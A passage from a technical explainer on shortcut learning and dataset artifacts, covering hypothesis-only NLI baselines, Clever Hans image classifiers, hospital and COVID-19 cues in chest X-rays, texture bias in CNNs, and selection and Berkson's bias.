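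That fall is hard to interpret because Mathew gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in the table of results. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model was right. If 45.8% is correct, the new training brought agreement close to that of a perfect model, but if 57.7% is correct, agreement was already too low and fell further. Mathew's graph of how reweighting strength affects the results is also a simulation, so the study is weak evidence that the method works.

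### Hypotheses written by language models

Having language models write the hypotheses might avoid the workers' habits. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI workers' instructions and captions from SNLI. They then trained a separate BERT classifier for each of the four sources, using only the hypotheses, and tested each classifier on all four sets.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
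|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Labels could be guessed from the hypothesis alone more often when language models wrote it than when workers did. At 96% accuracy, the calculation used for SNLI leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty per label, so the hypothesis supplies 1.30 of the 1.585 bits. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Some words that predict the label came from the prompt, such as "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, much as "outdoors" may have come from the workers' instructions.

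Every classifier beat chance on every set, so the pattern is not limited to the workers' sentences. The classifier trained on those sentences did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on the workers', which suggests that GPT-4 followed similar habits with fewer exceptions. It may have learned them from SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found little word overlap between the models' hypotheses and the workers', so verbatim copying is unlikely, but the models may still have learned the style. They had hoped to check this using models whose training data is public, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

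Even so, all four sets come from the same captions and the same instructions. The accuracies show that a pattern can carry over from human writers to language models when the task stays the same, but not that it holds in text written for other reasons.

### Benchmarks without the question or the image

Researchers now run similar tests on other benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests, where they show a model only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that reason step by step can still succeed on modern benchmarks without the question, and score higher than earlier models did. Sometimes the item is flawed, as when one option is of a different kind from the rest, and rewriting the options removes the advantage. At other times a model infers the missing question and answers it, which takes some of the knowledge the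 benchmark is meant to test. The paper therefore argues that accuracy without the question does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed.

*BenchMarker* (2026) offers a way to separate these cases. It prompts a model to answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A second prompt compares the guess with the real question to check whether someone who could answer one could probably answer the other.

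Some questions in image benchmarks can also be answered from part of the input. *ASTERISM* (2026) discards items that need only the text or only one of several images. One discarded item asks what a piece of code prints, and the text shows that it prints nothing, because 200 is not greater than 333. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) examines searches that combine a picture with an instruction for changing it. In one case, searching with only the instruction "Change to a barber shop and include only men posing for photograph" ranked the right picture first, while searching with only the starting picture ranked it 21,172nd. In another, searching with the picture alone found the target, while searching with the instruction alone ranked it 1,573rd.

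Some of these cues also hold outside the benchmark, as does the knowledge that experts are sentient. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) includes an item about the colour of a sidewalk, for which "gray" is the most likely answer without the picture, because sidewalks usually are gray. Such an item is a poor test of whether a model can use a picture, even though the pattern is true of most streets.

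Such items can also be rare. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, labels 185 of its 2,548 questions (about 7%) as answerable from the text alone. Accuracy on the questions that need the image was 65.8%. A model with that accuracy would score only 68.3% overall if it got all 185 of the others right, so those questions could inflate its score only slightly.

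## Source tags, hospital marks and texture in image classifiers

Photographs also contain cues that predict the label. Some come from the collection process, such as a copyright tag in the corner of a picture, or the metal letter that a technician lays beside a patient before an X-ray. Others belong to the object itself, such as an elephant's wrinkled grey skin, which a classifier can recognise while ignoring the animal's outline. Both kinds improve a model's predictions on the dataset where it learned them, but they differ greatly in how well they work on pictures from elsewhere.

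### A tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a model has to recognise 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that turns the small patches of an image into a statistical summary. The other was a deep neural network that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60. (Average precision is 100 when a model ranks every picture of a horse above every picture without one.)

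The researchers then worked out which pixels each model relied on. Their method works backward through the calculation from the model's score for "horse", dividing the score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the total. For the deep network, most of the score came from the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, it came mainly from the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag that people had not noticed despite using the benchmark widely.

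When the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network. A model that gives right answers by using a cue unrelated to the intended task, as the Fisher vector model did, is called a *Clever Hans predictor*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats the term as another name for reliance on a shortcut.

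The tag meets Dennett's criterion for a real pattern, at least in this dataset. If 500 of 10,000 pictures show a horse, and the tag appears on 100 of those and no others, stating which pictures show a horse takes about 2,860 bits without the tag and 2,420 with it. Using the tag saves about 440 bits, while describing a tag of 20 letters takes only about 100. The pattern might even continue in new pictures from the same supplier, if the supplier kept photographing horses.

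Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones together. It found that the Fisher vector model recognised some horse pictures by the horse and rider, others by hurdles and similar surroundings, and the rest by the tag. It also found a cue in the deep network that the researchers had missed when checking all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output.

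Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network ignored the tag partly because of its earlier training. ImageNet has categories such as zebra and sorrel (a reddish horse), so the network could already recognise horses before it was trained on PASCAL's pictures. But it still used the blue filling, which the researchers had added when they prepared those pictures.

### The tank story

The best-known Clever Hans predictor probably never existed. In the usual story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance in the army's own tests, because the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

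*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, which differ in most details. The network is supposed to tell tanks from empty woods, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. In some versions it detects clouds instead, and in others the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed. The author and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years and found none. The most likely origin is a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* reproduces the 1992 version, which already introduces the story as a "legend".

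Another popular example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention it alongside their horse example. The classifier did exist, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether volunteers could spot the fault from an explanation of its decisions. It shows that a classifier can learn to use snow, but it isn't evidence that this happens by accident.

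### Hospitals in chest X-rays

The effect of the collection process is better documented in medicine, where researchers can test a model on another hospital's patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and on 3,807 X-rays from hospitals in Indiana.

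Each network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from the two combined and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

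The combined score can be higher than the score for either hospital alone because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and only 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking for any sign of disease, would score 0.861. A network can get some of this benefit just by recognising where a film comes from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films.

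Some of the features that identify a hospital are easy to see, such as the metal tokens that mark a patient's left or right side. But cutting out the tokens wouldn't help much. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department films from inpatient films without a single error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's films with light and dark reversed. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the inpatient wards.

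The hospital cue had inflated the 0.931, so the drop to 0.815 makes the network look worse in Indiana than it was. Its score there was about the same as on Mount Sinai's films alone, and higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on a single hospital's films scored in Indiana.

To test whether the cue also did harm, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

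| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, new films from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new films from the same hospitals. On films from Indiana, they did best when the pneumonia rates were equal and the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis. The losses in Indiana are less certain than the gains at those hospitals, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

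The rates differed partly because the hospitals had different patients. Most of Mount Sinai's films came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The rates also differed partly because of labelling, since Mount Sinai's films counted as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Knowing that a film came from Mount Sinai therefore made a positive label more likely, but it couldn't help with films from a third hospital.

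### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on data gathered in the same way. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, while the 112,120 without it came from the NIH.

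Any feature that distinguishes a journal figure from an NIH film therefore also distinguishes the sick patients from the others. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a system can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. Specifying which 408 of the 112,528 films are positive takes about 3,900 bits, but no bits if the source of each film is already known.

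The networks did well on new films from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on the Valencia data to be less prone to shortcuts, because a single research team had published all the films. But these networks also did well on their own data and badly on the other dataset. Even in the Valencia data, the negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

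Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the original networks wasn't the problem. The gap also remained when a Valencia film counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check addressed a possible difference in what "COVID-19" meant in the two datasets, since journal figures are likely to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests.

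To find the cues, the researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film. This multiplied the estimated odds of COVID-19 in the negative film by about a million and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive film, and only four did on the negative one. This test used only one pair of films, but maps of the pixels that most affected the networks' outputs also often highlighted the markers. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative film, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also raised the estimated odds.

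Testing at another hospital would not catch every shortcut of this kind. A network can use a chest X-ray to predict a patient's sex and whether the beam entered from the front or the back. DeGrave and colleagues found that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If men were more likely to test positive, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 at many hospitals without detecting any sign of it in the lungs. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

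DeGrave told the Allen School that hospitals probably made little or no clinical use of such models. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone can separate positive X-rays from negative ones. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other cues, such as markers.

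A model's performance can also vary over time within a single hospital system. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set that ran until the start of 2022. The drop is not necessarily due to a shortcut, since the patients and the disease may have changed.

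### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Tags and markers get into pictures because of how somebody made or gathered them, whereas texture, such as an elephant's skin, belongs to the object itself. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, were found to rely heavily on texture. They apply small filters across the whole image and combine the results over larger and larger areas, and a common view was that they build up to an object's overall shape this way.

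In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the original photograph as a tabby cat and the altered one as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9% for the elephant.

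The full experiment used 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures, made from objects and textures in 16 categories. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Volunteers were told that there was no right answer, then saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

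| Who classified the pictures | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is a very useful cue for classifying ImageNet pictures, each of which belongs to one of 1,000 categories. One network could combine information only within squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The right category was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If all categories are equally common, encoding a label takes 9.97 bits without a model. A code that gives those five guesses a total probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other categories needs about 5.5 bits on average.

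Geirhos and colleagues then made a version of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the texture of every picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. When they tested the 9-pixel network on it without retraining, the right category was among its top five guesses 1.4% of the time. The same code would take about 11.6 bits per label, more than encoding the labels without a model. The full ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 92.9% on ImageNet to 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

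A ResNet-50 trained on the painted pictures chose the shape in 81% of its decisions on the cue-conflict pictures. It also performed better under almost every image distortion the researchers tried, except blurring. So the network's design doesn't force it to prefer texture.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether texture is easier than shape for networks to learn. They trained networks to classify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. The best-controlled comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's, so that the two cues differed only in size. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

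The researchers traced much of the preference to how people prepare the training pictures. Standard practice for ImageNet is to train the network on a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, to add variety. A crop that small usually leaves fur or skin recognisable but cuts off most of the outline. When the researchers cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's share of shape choices on the cue-conflict pictures rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

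Distorting the colours, adding blur and noise, using larger crops and training for longer had a larger effect, raising the share of shape choices to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 71.1%, so the ImageNet score alone would have given no reason to train a network this way. But accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Texture is therefore useful because it is a real property of the objects, but a network's preference for texture over shape depends partly on how people crop and alter the training images. Cropping, like the padding added around PASCAL's aeroplane images, is a choice about what enters the training data.

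### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict experiment doesn't show a texture bias, because its design has three faults. First, style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture as well as its texture. Second, the texture covered the whole image while the shape took up only part of it, so a network that adds up local evidence from everywhere will get more evidence for the texture. Third, the icons that volunteers clicked on showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged the volunteers towards shape.

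The second fault can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 trained on painted pictures mostly classified the same cue-conflict images by shape, even with the same texture in the background. The fault could still have exaggerated the preference for texture in ordinary networks.

Burgert and colleagues also object to tests in which two cues conflict. Such a test shows which cue the model follows, but the model may also depend heavily on the other one. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy the model kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping most edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

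They tested models and 20 volunteers on 800 photographs in 16 categories. This time the volunteers chose from a list of names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
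| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT, an image transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture but only 28% when they shuffled the tiles of the finer grid. Since shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, a network that relied on texture alone should have kept much more of its accuracy. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. It doesn't do so for every design, though. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy when they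 disrupted local shape.

The 80% and the 28% aren't directly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges that natural photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue, not eliminate it, and that the alterations may themselves cause errors.

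The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", so some of what they called texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both studies also found that the basic ResNet-50 differs from people. In the newer study, it lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened, while people lost about 2%. The newer study undermines the claim that convolutional networks prefer texture by nature, which Hermann and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt.

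Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which matters when judging stained tissue or skin, except for those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended most on texture. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline, so a person would also identify them by surface pattern.

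### What separates a tag from a texture

The tag on the horse photographs and the texture of the elephant's skin both predict the label on an i.i.d. test set, and both fail on some other pictures. Horse photographs from another supplier would lack the tag, although the horses would be no different. Elephant photographs taken in another country with another camera would still show the skin, because it is part of the animal. But the skin texture is missing from silhouettes, and often from drawings and statues, so a classifier that relies on it will do badly on those.

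Whether relying on texture is a shortcut depends on the target domain. Skin texture is good evidence for a camera that counts elephants at a waterhole, and a network trained to ignore it would lose useful information. Relying on it becomes a shortcut when a program has to recognise elephants in children's books. A copyright tag is poor evidence in both settings and helps only in sorting more pictures from the same supplier.

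The Fisher vector model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Boats usually float on water outside the dataset too, so the cue was more than an artifact of how the pictures were collected. But the model hadn't learned to recognise the boat itself, so it was likely to fail on boats in a yard or on a trailer.

A cue can hold in every hospital and still be no use to a doctor. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it would do well wherever doctors treat the condition that way. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis because they don't have a tube yet.

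## How selection creates correlations the world does not have

In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data, the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis because of how people had chosen the images. This is *selection bias*, a distortion that occurs when inclusion in a sample depends on the variables under study. It can create a correlation between unrelated variables.

### A clinic that admits two kinds of patient

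In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 10% have trait A, 10% have trait B, and the traits are independent. So 100 people have both traits, 900 have only A, 900 have only B, and 8,100 have neither. A clinic admits everyone with at least one of the traits, and a researcher studies its 1,900 patients.

| | People with B | People without B | Share with B, whole town | Share with B, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
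| With A | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Without A | 900 | 8,100 (none admitted) | 10% | 100% |

A and B are independent in the town. Everyone at the clinic has at least one of them, so a patient without A must have B. The correlation arises only because the sample leaves out the 8,100 people who have neither.

Listing which clinic patients have B takes about 1,896 bits if the receiver doesn't know who has A, and 469 bits if the receiver does. Knowing who has A saves more than 1,400 bits, so the pattern in the clinic's records is real by Dennett's criterion. Suppose the researcher then applies her code to the whole town, giving anyone without A a 99% chance of having B instead of treating it as certain. The code takes 5.4 bits per person, while one that ignores A and uses the town's 10% rate of B takes 0.47.

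Admission here has two causes, A and B. In a causal diagram, the arrows from A and B collide at admission, so epidemiologists call it a *collider*. Restricting a sample to one value of a collider usually makes its causes correlate. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even in an unrestricted sample. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that researchers can reach wrong conclusions if they fail to condition on a confounder or if they condition on a collider. Anyone who studies only the clinic's patients has conditioned on admission, whether or not they meant to.

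### Berkson's hospital

The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1946 in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. According to *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014), he pointed out that two diseases that are independent in the general population may become associated in a hospital study. His example was gallbladder inflammation and diabetes. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that either disease can put a person in hospital. The wards therefore contain many people with severe diabetes and healthy gallbladders, many with inflamed gallbladders and mild diabetes, and very few with severe forms of both.

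Real hospitals turn away many people who have a disease and admit many who have neither, but the effect still appears. Suppose each disease affects 10% of 100,000 people, independently, and sends 20% of those who have it to hospital. Everybody also has a 1% chance of admission for some other reason. A person with only one disease then has a 20.8% chance of admission, and a person with both has a 36.6% chance. The hospital admits about 366 people with both diseases, 1,872 with only gallbladder inflammation, 1,872 with only diabetes, and 810 with neither. Diabetes affects 16% of the gallbladder patients and 70% of the other patients, so someone relying on the hospital's records might conclude that an inflamed gallbladder protects against diabetes.

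The size of the distortion follows from the four admission rates. The *odds ratio* is the odds of diabetes among people with gallbladder inflammation divided by the odds among people without it, and it is 1 when the diseases are unrelated. Selection multiplies it by

(rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with only the first × rate with only the second)

which here is 0.366 × 0.01 / 0.208², or about 0.085. The factor is 1 if only one of the diseases affects admission. It is also 1 if each disease multiplies the chance of admission by a fixed amount whether or not the other is present, so a collider does not always create a correlation among the selected cases. Admission rates would rarely fit that condition exactly. In an algebraic treatment, *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* likewise traces the bias to the way different rates of hospitalisation combine.

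Berkson's bias does occur in autopsy records, which include only people who have died, though Snoep and colleagues doubt that it has mattered much in practice. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a Professor Henschen who claimed from autopsies that people with hardened arteries got cancer less often. The statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, answered with a small numerical example in which different risks of death produced the same pattern from two unrelated diseases. This showed that selection could explain the finding, but not that it did. *The Berkson bias in action* (Conn, Snyder and Atterbury, 1979) reports the bias in actual autopsy data on cirrhosis and bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining.

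Researchers can also introduce the bias by looking for cases in a convenient place. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a hypothetical class of medical students who check whether gout and rheumatoid arthritis are associated, in a population where they are not. Half the class reads 10,000 randomly chosen charts and finds no association. The others save time by using only the rheumatology clinic's patients, and conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis. Dataset builders make similar choices when they take photographs from one website or text that somebody chose to post.

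### Writers who discard sentences

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use selection to describe how people write examples. They start from an ideal they call a *competency problem*, a task in which no single feature of the input, such as one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They argue that understanding language should be a competency problem, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a bad review, with a negation or as sarcasm, and judges by how the words combine.

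Their model of a biased writer has three steps:

1. The writer draws an example from an ideal distribution, in which a given word goes equally often with label 0 and label 1.
2. If the example contains the word and has label 0, she rejects it with probability *r* and draws again.
3. She keeps any other example.

Of 100 drafts with the word, 50 have label 1 and she keeps them all. The other 50 have label 0, and she keeps 50(1 − *r*). Among the examples she keeps, the share with label 1 is therefore

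50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If she rejects half of the drafts that have the word and label 0, the share is 1/1.5, or 66.7%. Rejecting a tenth gives 52.6%, and rejecting nine tenths gives 90.9%.

Gardner and colleagues get the same result from a recurrence, which also covers the drafts without the word. Let *f* be the share of ideal examples that contain the word, and *q* the probability that the example she finally keeps contains the word and has label 1. The first draft has both with probability *f*/2. With probability *fr*/2 she rejects the first draft and starts again, with the same chance *q*. So *q* = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2)*q*, which gives *q* = *f*/(2 − *fr*). A similar equation shows that the kept example contains the word with probability *f*(2 − *r*)/(2 − *fr*). Dividing *q* by this probability gives 1/(2 − *r*) again. Since *f* cancels, rare and common words with the same rejection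 rate are equally skewed.

The writer selects examples much as the hospital selects patients in Berkson's example. The word and the label both affect whether an example is included, so inclusion is a collider. Putting the writer's four rates into the factor above gives 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when she rejects half. The odds of label 1 are then two to one for examples with the word, compared with even odds for those without it.

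Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as a rough approximation of the results of human bias. They don't claim that people actually write sentences by drawing them at random and discarding some.

### What more data does

Suppose a dataset has *n* examples containing the word. The observed share with label 1 will vary around 1/(2 − *r*), and since each example either has label 1 or doesn't, the variance of the share is the ordinary binomial one:

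[1 / (2 − r)] × [(1 − r) / (2 − r)] / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The variance formula printed in *Competency Problems* mistakenly squares the fraction before dividing by *n*. With no bias, it gives a variance of 1/(16*n*) instead of the fair-coin value of 1/(4*n*), which the paper's own test uses. The argument still holds, because under both formulas the variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows while the centre stays the same.

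To test for bias, Gardner and colleagues calculate a *z-statistic*, the distance between the observed share and 0.5 in units of the standard deviation expected without bias:

z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

The table gives the value to expect for a writer who rejects half of the drafts that contain the word and have label 0, and for one who rejects only 2% of them.

| Examples with the word | Standard deviation of the share, *r* = 0.5 | z, *r* = 0.5 (share 66.7%) | z, *r* = 0.02 (share 50.5%) |
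|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 33.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 points | 105 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 333 | 10.1 |

More data from the same writers doesn't change the skew, but it makes the skew easier to detect. A word with a 66.7% share saves about 0.08 bits each time it occurs. Adding it to a list of tell-tale words takes about 25 bits, so the entry yields a net saving only after some 300 occurrences. For the writer who rejects only 2%, it takes about 340,000. A learner that compresses its data therefore benefits from encoding a very slight habit only when the dataset is large enough.

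Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. This follows partly from their definition, which counts a deviation as an artifact only when it is statistically significant. When they kept a random 24% of the SNLI training set, far fewer words deviated significantly, even though the workers who wrote the sentences had the same habits.

Hiring more writers helps only if their habits differ. If half the writers avoid a word with label 0 and the other half avoid it equally often with label 1, the two habits cancel out in the pooled examples. But a habit that all the writers share, whether it comes from a worked example in the instructions or from the way most people use a word, skews the data no matter how many writers there are. The same is true of people who rate a model's answers.

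### Testing every word in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran their test on every word in SNLI, about 28,000 of them. SNLI has three labels, so without bias each would have a probability of one third given any word. Testing so many words at the usual significance level would produce many false positives, so they divided their level of 0.01 by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction), which sets the threshold at a z-statistic of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

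A very large number of words passed the new test. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by how strongly each one predicted a label, which picks out words like "sleeping" and "nobody". The new test also catches common words that are slightly skewed toward a label. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" and "near" are among the top five for entailment.

The test treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw. One worker could write many SNLI sentences, so if a few workers used a word often, its score would overstate the evidence that workers in general did. This matters most for words that barely pass the test.

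A statistically significant skew could still be too small to affect a model. To check, Gardner and colleagues gave single words instead of sentence pairs to two language models, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

| Training data | Label | Extra probability the model gave the label for high-scoring words |
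|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE has about a hundredth as much data, and Gardner and colleagues think this is probably why its effect is smaller, though the two models also differ. The researchers acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input, and that a model may treat the same word differently within a sentence.

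### Selection, common causes and labels that come first

A skewed word count does not show how the skew arose. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that the many kinds of selection bias in epidemiology share one structure, conditioning on a common effect of two variables. Two other structures can produce the same frequencies in a dataset.

A common cause can correlate a label with an irrelevant feature. In the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the hospital affected both the pneumonia rate and the marks on the film. In DeGrave and colleagues' data, the correlation arose in two steps, because the choice of films linked the diagnosis to the source, and the source determined how the markers looked.

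In the third structure, the label comes first and shapes the text, as in SNLI. Workers wrote one sentence per label for every caption, so neither the caption nor the worker can be a common cause that favours one label. The words that predict the label arose because workers knew which label they were writing for. Workers may have thought of several sentences and dropped some, as in Gardner and colleagues' model, but the dataset has no record of the dropped sentences.

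Of the other datasets that Poliak and colleagues could partly solve from the hypothesis alone, FN+ looks more like a common cause, because a clumsy word swap can make a sentence both ungrammatical and false. In SPR, the hypothesis itself determines the label. For example, a campaign can't be sentient, whatever the premise is. So none of the three datasets is simply a case of selecting from finished sentences.

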